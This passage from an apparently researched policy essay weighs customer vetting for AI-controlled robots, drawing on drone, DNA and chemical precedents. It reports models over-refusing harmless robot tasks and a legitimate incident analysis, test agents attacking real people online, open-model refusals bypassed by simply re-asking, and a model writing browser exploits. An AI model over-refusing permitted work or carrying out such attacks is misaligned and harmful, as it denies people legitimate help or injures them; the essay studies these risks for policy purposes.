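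Alt found signs that the safest models also refused harmless versions of the tasks. A customer whose robot keeps refusing harmless tasks has a reason to switch to a model that refuses less, and some of the models that refuse least are free to download.

### Why injuries change the case for vetting

A provider can vet customers before giving them access, or monitor them and close accounts after misuse. For software, monitoring often limits the damage, because a company can restore files from a backup and replace a stolen password. Perlo and colleagues stress that robots can cause immediate and irreversible injury, so a ban after the first incident comes too late to protect the person who was hurt.

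Providers also have less time to prevent harm. A delivery robot moving at 6 km/h could travel a kilometre in the ten minutes a reviewer takes to read a flagged request. Even the specialists at the UK AI Security Institute took three days to notice that their test agents were attacking real people online. Automatic blocking is faster than human review, but it has to recognise the danger from a sentence such as "put the can on the burner". An emergency stop next to the machine will usually work better than anything a provider can do remotely.

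Robots could also remove the need for an accomplice. Someone who wants to have another person hurt without being present now has to find somebody willing to do it, who may refuse, ask for money, go to the police or testify later. Vermeer and colleagues expect that hijacked robots would let individuals commit crimes with less risk of injury or identification. With a robot, the model would have to refuse in the accomplice's place, and Sun and colleagues found that models don't do this reliably. A provider that knows its customers could restore some of the deterrent, because the robot's instructions would be traceable to a real person.

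Identity checks work best against people who would be deterred by having to give their name. They do little to stop someone who expects to be caught or uses a stolen account, and nothing to stop misuse of a robot whose AI runs entirely on board.

### The case against special checks

Someone who wants to hurt a person today has cheaper and more reliable ways to do it than using a humanoid that costs $29,600 and struggles with precise contact. *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* lists cost, short battery life and safety as barriers to everyday household use, and concludes that humanoids need major technical advances before they can work safely among the general public. These limits are a good reason to doubt that humanoids will be used in many crimes soon, but they apply less to drones and vehicles, which already move fast and can do harm just by crashing. The barriers are also falling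 quickly, and IDC now expects manufacturers to ship 750,000 humanoids in 2030.

Vermeer and colleagues, who wrote the alarming scenarios, think the benefits of capable robots will probably outweigh the risks in most settings. They also think existing good practice for machines under computer control could reduce the risks if companies applied it properly, though IOActive's results suggest that some don't. Stanford's examples of the benefits include lifting patients and filling jobs for which employers can't find workers. A care home that had to document its staff's qualifications before using a lifting robot might reasonably decide to go without one, and its residents would be worse off.

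The law already covers much of this. A person who sets a robot on someone can face the same charges as a person who uses a car as a weapon. Manufacturers can be liable for defective products, and machinery has to meet safety rules. Perlo and colleagues found policies in the US, the EU and the UK insufficient, mainly because regulators wrote the robot rules for machines with far less autonomy. They also found that the EU's AI Act and its machinery rules overlap confusingly, and that it is often unclear who should pay when a highly autonomous system makes a bad decision. Clearer liability rules might help most victims more than vetting customers would, since accidents are likely to be far more common than attacks.

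Liability and criminal law both depend on finding whoever was responsible. RAND ran an exercise four times in which participants played senior US officials facing a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) report in *Infinite Potential* that participants wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or the AI itself. The lawyer of a pedestrian injured by a robot would also have to work out who was responsible, though on a smaller scale.

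California could act quickly against Waymo because it knew which company ran the cars and had the power to take them off the freeway. Anthropic doesn't require customers to apply before they connect Claude to a machine, so it probably has no list of who is using Claude to run robots, or where.

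## How customer checks would tighten for robot operators

No AI provider appears to have published a scheme for vetting customers who use its models to control robots, and no government appears to require one. Anthropic's rules for physical equipment come closest, but they don't require vetting customers in advance. A stricter scheme would have to borrow from checks used elsewhere. China registers drones under their owners' real names and has begun to assign ID numbers to humanoid robots, DNA manufacturers screen their orders, and European chemical sellers check who is buying the ingredients of explosives. These checks have a mixed record, and some of their failures would also occur with robots.

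### Registering the operator and the machine

An identity check shows who opened an AI account, but not which machine the account controls. Drone rules link the two. Under a Chinese standard that took effect on 1 May 2026, a drone must be unable to fly before activation and after deactivation, according to Science and Technology Daily (2025), so a drone won't take off if its owner skips registration. A second standard requires drones to send their identity, location, speed and status to the authorities from the moment they switch on, China Daily reports. Older drones have a transition period until 2029, according to *Civil Unmanned Aircraft System Operational Identification Progress in China*, a Chinese paper for ICAO, the UN's aviation agency.

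The United States relies more on the owner. Its Remote ID rule makes most registered drones broadcast their identifier and position, along with the location of the controller or take-off point, over Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. Only the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and authorised police and security staff can match the identifier to a name. In April 2025, a year after the FAA began full enforcement, 50 percent of commercial drone registrations and 31 percent of recreational ones had Remote ID equipment, according to ASSURE's *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (2025), a university study for the FAA. Compliance is probably higher, because some of the other owners may have stopped flying or may fly only at approved sites where the rule doesn't apply.

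Police can also struggle to trace a drone that complies. McNabb (2025), in *Three Take-Aways From the FAA's Assure A50 sUAS Traffic Analysis Study*, reports that sensors reliably picked up Remote ID signals within a mile and almost never beyond ten. *Drones take flight, so do concerns about safety*, from GAO, which audits for Congress, lists finding the operator as one of the biggest difficulties for police. Local forces told GAO they knew little about Remote ID or how to use it. In January 2026 the FAA showed GAO that it had built a tool for looking up registrations.

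China launched a numbering system for humanoid robots in May 2026. Each robot gets a 29-character code that combines country, manufacturer and model codes with a serial number. Xinhua's *China rolls out "digital ID" system to regulate booming humanoid robot sector* (2026) describes a rule of "no code, no market access" and reports that more than 28,000 robots already have codes. But the standards so far are group standards, which industry bodies write and companies adopt voluntarily. Mandatory standards are still in development, according to Guangming Daily's *Humanoid Robots Are Getting ID Codes* (2026).

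The code identifies the maker and the machine, not the operator. Its most useful feature for customer checks may be the rule for replacing key parts. 周 (2026), in *人形机器人拥有“身份证” 行业探索全生命周期管理*, explains that a service company replacing a key part must get authorisation, link the code to the robot again and retest the robot. An owner who replaces the control software at home could ignore this rule, but a repair shop that wants to stay in business has a reason to follow it.

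An AI provider could adapt the drone activation rule. The robot would hold a secret key in its hardware and use it to sign a challenge at the start of each session, much as an agent uses a signed credential. The provider would then know that the account was controlling a particular registered humanoid. Customers could avoid this check by claiming to be running only a simulation. To prevent that, the robot would have to reject commands from any account not registered to it, which only the robot's maker can arrange.

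Several companies may share control of one robot. *汉坤具身智能数据合规与治理系列（五）* (陈, 原 and 李, 2026), a guide from the Chinese law firm Han Kun, distinguishes the customer, who buys or deploys the robot, from the user, who handles it. It advises companies to establish who sets the robot's permitted movements, who can update or stop it remotely, and who holds the records needed to reconstruct an accident. Registration would help an injured person more if it listed all of these companies, not just the buyer.

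### Reviewing the purpose before the sale

Companies that make DNA to order have long experience judging customers' intentions. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group founded in 2009, compare each order with the sequences of dangerous organisms and vet the buyer. These checks are largely voluntary. The US government issued a framework in 2024 that would have required federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers that screen, but in May 2025 the president ordered agencies to revise or replace it.

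The screening has performed badly in a realistic test. With the FBI's approval, Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of MIT used a pseudonym and simple methods to disguise the orders when they requested fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers. They reported in 2024 that 36 had shipped them, even though the suppliers had agreed on what to look for and could examine the orders. The fragments alone could not infect anyone, and assembling them into a virus takes considerable skill.

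A robot seller can learn less from an order than a DNA seller can. A DNA order contains the sequence, which is evidence of what the customer could do with it. An order for a humanoid robot looks the same whether the buyer wants to stack boxes or attack somebody, so the seller depends on the buyer's description of the intended use and on facts about the buyer.

Sellers of explosives precursors, chemicals that people can use to make bombs, face the same difficulty. Since February 2021 the EU has barred the public from buying certain chemicals in strong concentrations, although member states can license some sales. Business buyers have to show identification and state their trade and the intended use. The seller must keep the record for 18 months and report suspicious transactions within 24 hours. After checking a customer, the seller need not repeat the check for a year unless an order differs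 significantly from earlier ones.

The concentration limit spares most ordinary shoppers from any check, and a strength limit could do the same for robot buyers. But asking buyers to state their trade is a weak test. Anders Breivik set up a farm business in Norway and used it to buy fertiliser for the bomb that killed eight people in Oslo in 2011. A warehouse company buying a strong robot would look as ordinary as a farm buying fertiliser.

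In October 2022, six robotics companies (Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree) pledged not to put weapons on their general-purpose robots or help others do so. They also said they would review customers' intended applications "when possible". The pledge included no procedure for the reviews, no audit and no penalty.

Weapons have been mounted on robot dogs that look much like Unitree's. In 2024 the US company Throwflame began selling one with a flamethrower for $9,420, and that May Chinese soldiers demonstrated others carrying rifles during an exercise with Cambodia. Unitree said it did not sell to the military. That may be true, since a buyer can add a weapon later or resell the robot, and a review at the first sale can do little to control either.

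Distributors may be better placed than makers to question customers. Ars Technica's *US distributor of China’s most popular humanoid robots pivots after US ban* (2026) reports that Harvard, MIT, Amazon and Nvidia bought Unitree robots through RoboStore, Unitree's main North American distributor. RoboStore dealt with those buyers directly and could have compared each order with what the buyer does. But a distributor earns nothing from a sale it refuses, so a rule would probably need to require it to keep records, as the precursor law does.

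The US government has instead screened the manufacturers. On 27 July 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) barred new foreign-made humanoid and four-legged robots from the US market over concerns about supply chains, spying and remote takeover, according to ASIS International's *In the Doghouse*. Previously approved models remain legal, and industrial arms, stationary robots and robots under 4.4 pounds (2 kg) are exempt. The ban could reduce the risk of a hijacked fleet or a malicious update from a foreign maker, but it does not affect what an American buyer does with an American robot. It also makes it harder for researchers and startups with no harmful purpose to get cheap robots.

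### Limits on places, payloads and tasks

Approving a robot's purpose has little effect unless something restricts the robot to that purpose. Vermeer and colleagues set out a range of limits for robots, most of which would depend on context. A robot vacuum cleaner could work in homes with few restrictions but would be banned from a military command centre, where the risk of spying outweighs the saving in labour. They would also have designers include only the functions a job requires, to minimise what a hijacker could do with the robot. For example, a care robot might have a limited grip, and a gardening robot a limited speed.

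The outright bans they propose are narrower. They recommend banning the production and sale of weaponised, generally capable robots with human-level AI in all civilian settings. They also suggest that governments could ban all civilian robots from carrying weapons, and could forbid fully autonomous operations that make and deliver hazardous materials where the benefits don't justify the extreme risk. Unlike the 2022 pledge, these bans would bind a customer who doesn't mention weapons at purchase and adds one later.

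Keep-out zones would limit where robots go. Radio transmitters around a refinery, for example, would warn robots away, and every mobile robot would need a receiver that makes it stay out. Experience with drones suggests that the limit should be built into the machine. US rules generally cap small drones at 400 feet, but nothing physically stops most of them from climbing higher. AIN's *Drones flying too high, FAA-backed study finds* (2025) reports that of 6,037 flights with altitude data, 573 reached between 400 and 500 feet and 781 went higher, together more than one in five. Some of those pilots may have had permission.

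Manufacturers can also remove the limits they build into software. DJI, the Chinese company whose drones dominate the US market, used to ship them with geofencing, which blocks flights into restricted areas. DJI removed it, and ASSURE warns that this may lead to more flights over protected sites. A scheme that relied on a manufacturer's geofencing would therefore need a rule that stopped the manufacturer from removing it.

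RAND's proposals against hijacking take a different approach from customer checks. Vermeer and colleagues suggest letting mobile robots receive wireless signals only from authorised control sources, such as an encrypted channel to a human controller. They also suggest that robots take software updates only while at rest and plugged in to an authorised charging station. These measures would make it much harder for a passing attacker to hijack a robot. They might not have protected the lawnmowers that IOActive could command through the manufacturer's server, because regulators would probably count that server as an authorised source.

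If applied strictly, the wireless rule would also cut a robot off from an AI model in the cloud. The customer would then use a model on the robot itself, and the provider could no longer refuse requests, read logs or close the account. Regulators could avoid this by treating a vetted AI provider as an authorised source, but each added source gives attackers another place to break in.

Vermeer and colleagues accept that their restrictions have drawbacks. The mobility and dexterity that make a robot dangerous also make it useful, and they find few, if any, comprehensive restrictions that wouldn't hurt economic competitiveness. Law-abiding companies could design products that meet the wording of a ban but defeat its purpose, rogue companies could ignore it, and inspectors could not visit millions of robots.

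Testing before sale might catch some of the failures that inspectors would miss. *EmbodiedGovBench* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a benchmark that checks whether a robot stays within its permissions when it could exceed them, for instance by opening a restricted door. A robot can finish its task perfectly and still fail this test. Perlo and colleagues recommend mandatory testing and certification. Either approach would let an AI provider ask a customer for the robot's test results instead of trusting a description of its safety features.

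### Recording where robots go

Chinese regulators can follow a compliant drone for its whole flight, whereas US police have to be near one to receive its signal. The FAA originally proposed sending Remote ID data over the internet as well, but dropped the idea after public objections and technical problems. The American approach protects pilots' privacy better but leaves most flights unobserved.

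More data would not automatically bring more enforcement. FAA (2026) lists fines of $1,771 to $36,770 for 18 drone operations between 2023 and 2025, and action against the licences of eight pilots in 2025. The sensors in the university study recorded 1,354 flights above 400 feet at a few sites. Most flights last less than 35 minutes, so the pilot has often left before anyone can respond. The FAA has since adopted a policy that requires legal action when a drone endangers the public, with fines of up to $75,000 per violation.

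Most operators are harmless, which makes the dangerous ones harder to identify. ASSURE's *Analyze Drone Traffic* project found that drones mostly fly low, slowly and close to the operator, in places with few people. Newsweek's *Trump administration expands federal effort to combat drone threats* (2026) reports that more than a million drones are registered and that the authorities still struggle to distinguish routine flights from careless or malicious ones.

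A robot fleet would produce far more data than anyone could read. If 200 delivery robots each recorded their position once a second for ten hours a day, they would produce 7.2 million records daily. The operator could instead set alerts for events such as a robot leaving its area or a controller blocking an unsafe speed, and keep the full record for investigations.

The record has to show more than the robot's movements to be useful after an accident. Qin and colleagues want an audit to establish who requested an action, what carried it out, which permission check applied and whether a human intervened. 周 reports that Xie Shaofeng, who chairs the committee behind China's humanoid codes, made a similar point about liability, saying that without trustworthy data, investigators can't easily tell whether the user made a mistake or the robot was defective. The AI provider holds the instruction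 and the model's response, while the robot or its maker holds the rest of the evidence.

Homes need different treatment because a robot with cameras and microphones can follow people from room to room. Perlo and colleagues warn that someone in a government or company with access to the data could monitor residents around the clock. Even mechanical data could reveal when a family is at home. According to an account cited in Biometric Update's *China creates digital ID for humanoid robots*, the Chinese platform also covers the setting in which a robot works and live data on joint wear and battery status.

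A household's log could stay encrypted on the robot. The owner could release it after an injury, and a court could order its release. This would not detect a malicious owner in advance, but continuous monitoring of every home would mostly produce false alarms and would expose the private lives of everyone else.

### Stopping a robot without hurting anyone

Closing a customer's account could injure a patient if the customer's robot is lifting them at the time, whereas closing an ordinary account stops software without endangering anyone nearby. Soha's *Trung Quốc cấp căn cước robot hình người* (2026) explains that a two-legged robot has to keep balancing, so a power cut or software fault can bring down a machine weighing tens of kilograms. A drone that loses control may fall on someone, and a delivery robot that freezes on a crossing is in the path of traffic.

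Vermeer and colleagues propose a ranked set of shutdown modes in which the robot first avoids people, then avoids critical infrastructure, and then moves to a safe place to wait for repair. A ground robot in a crowded square can usually stand still until there's a clear path. A drone needs a place to land or, if it can't reach one, a place to crash without killing anybody. The robot has to be able to carry out these steps by itself, because a lost connection may be the reason for the shutdown.

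The Chinese drone standard is a possible model for revoking access more gently in cases that aren't urgent. Deactivation prevents a drone from taking off, so the authorities can withdraw permission between flights. An AI provider could similarly let a robot finish its task and return to its charger before a ban takes effect. This delay would be reasonable if a customer had an unpaid bill or an expired document, but not if they were using the robot to attack someone.

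In an emergency, the delay between a command and the robot's response also matters. A delivery robot moving at 6 km/h travels about 3.3 metres in two seconds, far enough to hit a pedestrian. Qin and colleagues propose measuring how long a robot takes to accept a human override. A provider could set a maximum delay that robots must meet before it allows access in public places.

If a provider suspended a delivery firm's whole fleet, 200 robots might block pavements and wheelchair ramps across a city. The provider would have to cut off new deliveries but leave navigation working, so that the firm could bring the robots back in groups. A fleet-wide stop command would also attract attackers. RAND's proposal would encrypt the command channel and limit it to authorised human controllers. A scheme could also require two people to approve any fleet-wide stop.

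### What would trigger a stricter check

China's drone rules already vary with weight. Owners of drones under 4 kg must register them under their real names but need no pilot's licence in approved airspace, according to KrASIA's *China's tighter drone rules usher in industry adjustment period*. At the end of 2024, China had more than 2.17 million registered drones and about 273,000 licensed pilots. Registration is simple and applies to nearly all owners, while the more demanding licensing check applies to far fewer people.

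The threshold for stricter customer checks should reflect the injury a robot could cause in its worst permitted use, because weight alone would be a poor guide. A 200 kg robot has a hundred times as much kinetic energy as a 2 kg one at the same speed, but doubling a robot's speed also quadruples its energy. Grip strength and the tools a robot can hold matter too, since a light robot arm with a kitchen knife can be more dangerous than a heavy floor scrubber.

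The number of robots matters because one instruction, stolen password or faulty update could affect all of them. But if stricter checks began at a fixed number of robots, customers could avoid them by dividing a fleet among several companies, as some bank customers split cash deposits to avoid reports. The provider would have to count all robots under common ownership, which would require checking who owns each company. OpenAI and Anthropic don't mention ownership checks on their help pages.

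A more capable model can make the same robot more dangerous. A robot that follows a painted line does little damage if given a malicious instruction, whereas one that plans its own tasks could do much more. China's standard calls for a new test when a service company replaces a key part. A new model may change a robot's behaviour more than a new motor does, so it should arguably require a new test too.

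Place can matter more than the other three triggers. A powerful robot in a fenced yard with nobody inside may need fewer checks than a weaker one in a nursery. Because robots move, a check based on place only works if the robot can detect where it is and stops when it leaves that place.

### Three customers

Suppose three customers ask the same provider for a model to control robots. A household has one humanoid for chores. A delivery firm has 200 wheeled robots on city pavements. A workshop owner has a single humanoid and wants to remove its maker's limits on speed and force. The table shows what each might have to do under a scheme based on these precedents.

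| Check | Household | Delivery firm | Workshop owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | One adult registers the robot | The firm, its owners, every robot and a named safety manager | The owner, the robot and everyone who will run it |
| Purpose | Chooses domestic use from a list | Explains its service and shows insurance | Shows independent evidence that the work needs higher limits |
| Scope | Maker's limits, no added tools | Approved streets, 6 km/h, parcels only | A fenced area, with the limits restored when the gate opens |
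| Monitoring | Log stays on the robot | Alerts go to the firm, and serious ones to the provider | Full log goes to an independent assessor |
| Revocation | Takes effect once the robot has parked | Robots return in groups, with an emergency stop for each | Wired emergency stop, tested before access begins |

The household gets the lightest checks because it has one robot with its limits intact. The scheme would not identify a household member who could become violent, but after an attack it would give the police a registered owner and a log, which might deter some people. Asking every family why it wants a robot would reveal little, because millions would give the same answer, housework.

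The delivery firm's business is more ordinary than the workshop owner's, but the firm needs more checks than the household because an error could spread to 200 machines among strangers. Shanghai already makes similar demands of drone businesses. The city government's *Shanghai to implement new drone regulations* (2026) lists real-name registration, suitable qualifications and insurance for commercial flights, along with a duty for companies that lease out drones to tell users about their legal obligations. The city had nearly 800 registered drone operators by the end of 2025, and they and other owners made more than 3.2 million flights that year. The requirements evidently didn't prevent a large industry from operating, although these figures don't show how many small firms they kept out.

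Removing the limits moves the workshop owner to the strictest tier. He might have a good reason, such as testing how a robot recovers from a fall, and a university lab could support the same request with an approved protocol. If he has no independent evidence of his reason, the provider should refuse, since the limits are the main protection for anyone nearby. But a refusal wouldn't put the limits back. He could remove them first, describe himself as a household and send requests that look like everyone else's, and the provider might not notice unless the robot reported the change when it signed in.

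The same person may also move between tiers. If the delivery firm sells ten old robots to the workshop owner, the firm's approval should not go with them. Lao Động's *China identifies real drones* and other accounts of drone registration describe checks on current owners. For robots, the transfer would need to cancel the old registration, and the robots would not move until the buyer registered.

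### Who would pay and who would decide

Fixed costs would fall hardest on small customers. If the paperwork for a purpose review cost an assumed $5,000, the delivery firm would pay $25 per robot and a startup with one prototype would pay the full $5,000. Researchers would have the same problem, and they often need to change a robot's software or push it past its normal limits. A university could hold one approval for all its laboratories and review individual experiments itself, much as it already does for hazardous biology. Independent inventors would have no institution to do this, so a scheme would need a cheap route for small robots in enclosed spaces.

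Registration could also make it easier to impose harsher rules later. Beijing planned to ban people from buying, selling or leasing drones in the city, or bringing them in, from May 2026. Lao Động reports that existing owners could keep up to three per address if they registered with the police by 30 April. The news site DroneLife has since reported that Beijing would prohibit private possession from 15 November. A ban is much easier to enforce when the government already has a register of owners, so robot owners would have reason to worry even if the first scheme were mild.

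An AI provider could run a scheme alone for its own models and could start soonest, but it sees only part of the system and has a commercial interest in approving customers. China has given the job to a committee under its industry ministry. SESEC's *List of Members of the First Standardization Technical Committee on Humanoid Robots* (2026) names Wang Xingxing of Unitree and Peng Zhihui of AGIBOT among the deputy chairs. They know the technology well, but their companies make more than half of the world's humanoids, and rules that suit them could be expensive for a smaller rival.

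Vermeer and colleagues recommend that governments create dedicated institutions now, before designs and habits become hard to change. They point to US aviation, where the FAA regulates flying and the separate National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents. The same separation would be useful for robots, because an investigator may have to conclude that the regulator approved the wrong operator.

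A regulator would first need to know where the robots are. Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, finds that no widely adopted public framework tracks the deployment of embodied AI quickly and precisely enough. Liu is mainly concerned with jobs and market power, but the paper's proposal to place responsibility with whichever company has control would also suit safety. The EU's Machinery Regulation, which generally applies from 20 January 2027, will set safety requirements for the machines but won't require an AI provider to ask who is directing them.

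Insurers could take on some of the vetting. If operators had to insure every commercial robot, as they do commercial drones in Shanghai, insurers would have their own money at stake when they judged the operator, the site and the safety record. They would charge the workshop owner much more than the delivery firm, or turn him away. Insurers have little accident data on robots that take instructions from general-purpose models, so their early prices would be guesses. They would focus more on frequent accidents than on rare deliberate attacks, which policies would probably exclude.

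## Downloadable models and suppliers outside the scheme

Customer checks work only if the seller can refuse a customer. A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer refuse users, log what they do, or close their accounts.

A model's own refusals are a poor substitute for customer checks. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that developers can train an open model to decline harmful requests, but anyone who has the weights can often undo that training easily. The institute's testers rarely needed to undo it. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, and they got past the refusal by asking again a few times. A developer that discovers a danger after release can publish a safer version but can't recall the old copies.

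Signed agent credentials still work when the agent runs on a downloaded model, because the service that receives a request checks them. If a bearings supplier accepts orders only from agents that carry a company's credential, an agent running on a downloaded model has to show one too. Credentials don't help the owner of a server that the agent breaks into.

### How far behind open models are

How much this matters depends on how good the open models are. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took the best open model's score on a general index and looked up when a publicly available closed model first scored as high. On 3 December the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, which was 93 days behind. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

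Agents need a harder test because they have to keep a long task going. UK AISI used a simulated company network in which an attack takes 32 steps, and estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026, got as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older, while on short hacking tasks it was four months behind. The research group Epoch AI found a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, in *Open-weight models*.

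| Ability | Best open model | Lag | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days | Raschka, December 2026 |
| General, American models only | Amazon Ergo | 177 days | Raschka, December 2026 |
| Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months | UK AISI, July 2026 |
| Long simulated attack | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months | UK AISI, July 2026 |
| Hacking, combined index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI, October 2026 |
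| Reasoning about furniture assembly | Not named | About 7 months | Epoch AI, September 2026 |

The general figure may understate how far open models lag. *How far behind are open models* compared public and private benchmarks and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost half, though it notes that outside hosting companies may run open models badly and so make them look worse. All these lags are measured against models the public can use, and the laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

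It is much harder to estimate how many months downloadable models trail the best ones in robot control. Epoch AI's furniture test used 60 photographs of three builds to check whether a model understood what it was looking at. A robot needs that ability, but the test didn't measure whether a model could move an arm. Alt's simulated tests are better evidence of danger. The three open-weight models usually succeeded in carrying out the harmful action, so they were already competent enough for simple tasks with an arm. Someone who wants a robot to do something crude and harmful may not need the best model.

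By Raschka's measure, the first closed model to score as high as Ergo was Claude Fable 5, which the US government barred foreigners from using in June. Amazon published Ergo's weights on 1 December for anyone to download. The comparison gives some idea of how long a restriction on one company's model can stay effective, although a general index doesn't show that Ergo can hack as well as Fable 5.

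### What a few months are worth

The best reply is that a delay still helps, because vetted defenders can use the strongest closed models to find and fix flaws before everyone else gets similar tools. Project Glasswing's partners made their reported finds in about four months, within the lag that UK AISI measured.

Software users stay exposed to a known flaw until the fix reaches them. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had written attacks on six Firefox releases for about $1,000 apiece, each needing only a single click from the victim. The model worked from security fixes that were public but hadn't yet reached users, and those fixes revealed where the flaws were. OpenAI and Anthropic make customers apply to do this kind of work, but anyone can download GLM-5.3 for free. A Semafor column from the summer, *It's time to learn to live with open-source AI*, said Chinese open models weren't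 yet capable enough to do much damage. That looks too optimistic after the Firefox result, though most would-be attackers probably lack the setup that Epoch AI's researchers built.

Checks don't necessarily make an attack more expensive either. A 100-million-token attempt at the simulated network cost UK AISI about $85 with Opus, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could buy about 70 DeepSeek attempts for the price of one with Opus. Within limits, extra computing can make up for a weaker model, and Goemans and colleagues see this as a threat to any policy that relies on closed models keeping a lead. DeepSeek V4-Pro still did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5 in that test, and running it 70 times would not help if every attempt stalled at the same step.

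### Do strict checks drive customers away?

The Cato Institute fears that checks would drive honest customers to models that no American company can monitor. If many left, providers would know less about how people use AI, and the checks would mostly inconvenience the customers who stayed.

American firms use unchecked models. In November 2026, the Republican chairmen of two House committees published an investigation of Chinese models. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) highlights the investigation's figure from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. In August, 60 percent of OpenRouter's American token requests went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. The chairmen warn that such data could badly understate the total, because it misses firms that run the models on their own servers. It could also overstate the share among ordinary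 businesses, since people who use a router can switch models easily and probably shop around on price.

The investigation looked closely at three firms. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that Airbnb uses Alibaba's models in customer support, DoorDash has deployed several Chinese model families, and Anysphere built the model behind its Cursor coding tool on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Airbnb told CNBC that its AI work ran overwhelmingly on American models, according to Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*.

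None of this shows that ID checks caused the switch. All three firms said they chose models on performance, cost, latency and flexibility, and American models can cost up to 30 times more per token. Anthropic's checks also started too late to explain the switch. The committees wrote to Airbnb and Anysphere in April, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026), and Anthropic's checks began that same month. OpenAI's checks on organisations had begun a year earlier, so they could have played some part.

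The June shutdown is a little more plausible as a cause. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, August 2026) described the previous two months as a breakout period for open models, which roughly matches the weeks after Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. But Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 also came out that summer, which is an obvious alternative explanation. Fable 5 had also been on sale for only three days when it was switched off, so few customers had built anything on it. OpenRouter's daily traffic between 12 June and 1 July would be a better test, because it could show whether Fable 5's users moved to open models or to another closed one, and whether they came back.

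The clearest case of a customer switching to a downloadable model followed a refusal rather than an ID check. Commercial models refused to help Hugging Face analyse the July break-in, so it used GLM-5.2 instead, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Hugging Face was an honest customer with an urgent need, and vetting it beforehand would have kept it on a monitored model. The case therefore supports quick approvals at least as much as it counts against checks.

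### Hosting companies

Many people who use open models still have a supplier. Kimi K3 has more than two trillion parameters, which would fill over two terabytes of memory at one byte each, so most customers pay a hosting company to run a model that size. One such host, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, about twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March, according to Cloutier and colleagues. A host has its customers' accounts and payment details, and it can cut a customer off.

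Governments could therefore ask hosts to vet customers who want a model with dangerous abilities. This would be a new duty, since Egan and Heim's proposal for cloud companies largely left out running finished models. Vetting would work best for the largest models. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics chips match the leading ones within a year or less, and after that customers can run a comparable model without a host. Customers could also move to a host in a country without the rule.

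Stopping the downloads would be harder. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told CNBC that a US ban could conflict with the constitutional protection of speech. He and another analyst preferred rules on what government contractors may use. The House chairmen likewise want Chinese models out of federal systems and sensitive infrastructure. Such rules would bind companies that could lose contracts, but they would not stop a ransomware gang from using the models.

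### China's draft export controls

China has more influence over the supply, because its companies publish most of the leading open models. On 16 October 2026 its commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's export-control list, 23 of them in AI. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that exporters would need a licence for the weights, source code and other core technology of any model that passes one of three thresholds:

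- at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training
- at least two trillion parameters
- a place in the world's top ten on measures such as performance, usage or safety

No released Chinese model had reached the first threshold by 20 October, and the largest had used about a fifth of that computing. Four had passed the second threshold. The third is worded so loosely that it could cover a model that leads on one narrow measure. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* says the limits apply to models trained on "important data", which would make them narrower. Running a covered model on servers abroad would count as an export. The draft would also ban some exports completely, including agents designed for national defence, according to Boston 25 News' *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*.

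China's proposed export controls don't cover technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers, and the ministry promises automatic licences for open-source development, under which an export can go ahead once the company registers it (Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*). This gives developers a reason to publish large models before the rule becomes final. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, while the ministries were still taking comments, though it may have planned to do so anyway.

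Registration began immediately, before the list was final. Registrants must state the recipient, the user and the end use, which is close to what a bank or a chemical seller asks. A company that licenses its model to one foreign buyer can provide this information, but one that posts the weights online can't, because it doesn't know who will download them.

A stricter final rule could strengthen American customer checks more than most American laws do. If Chinese developers stopped publishing weights, the best new downloadable models might be American ones such as Ergo, and the general lag would be closer to six months than three. Weights that are already public would still circulate.

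### Robots still have sellers

When a humanoid robot's AI runs on board and the AI's developer has no account to close, the company that sells the robot may be the only one that can still refuse a customer, because the robot itself can't be downloaded. The seller can decline the sale, and it can build the robot to ignore commands until the owner registers.

Most of those sellers are Chinese. According to IDC, companies outside China, including American ones, together account for under 5 percent of humanoid shipments. American rules on robot makers would therefore cover only a small part of world supply, although American firms are much stronger in driverless cars.

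The US government can't order a factory in Hangzhou to vet its buyers, but it can set conditions for selling in America. It used this power bluntly in July when it barred new foreign-made robots, though the Department of War can exempt a robot that it finds doesn't pose an unacceptable risk (FCC (2026)). That test concerns the device, but the department could in principle also ask how the maker vets buyers. But a maker that has already lost the American market for its new models has less reason to agree, and it can go on selling the old ones. China's commerce ministry called the bar discrimination against Chinese companies (MOFCOM (2026)), so it seems unlikely to press them to vet buyers on Washington's behalf, though Beijing could order such checks for its own reasons.

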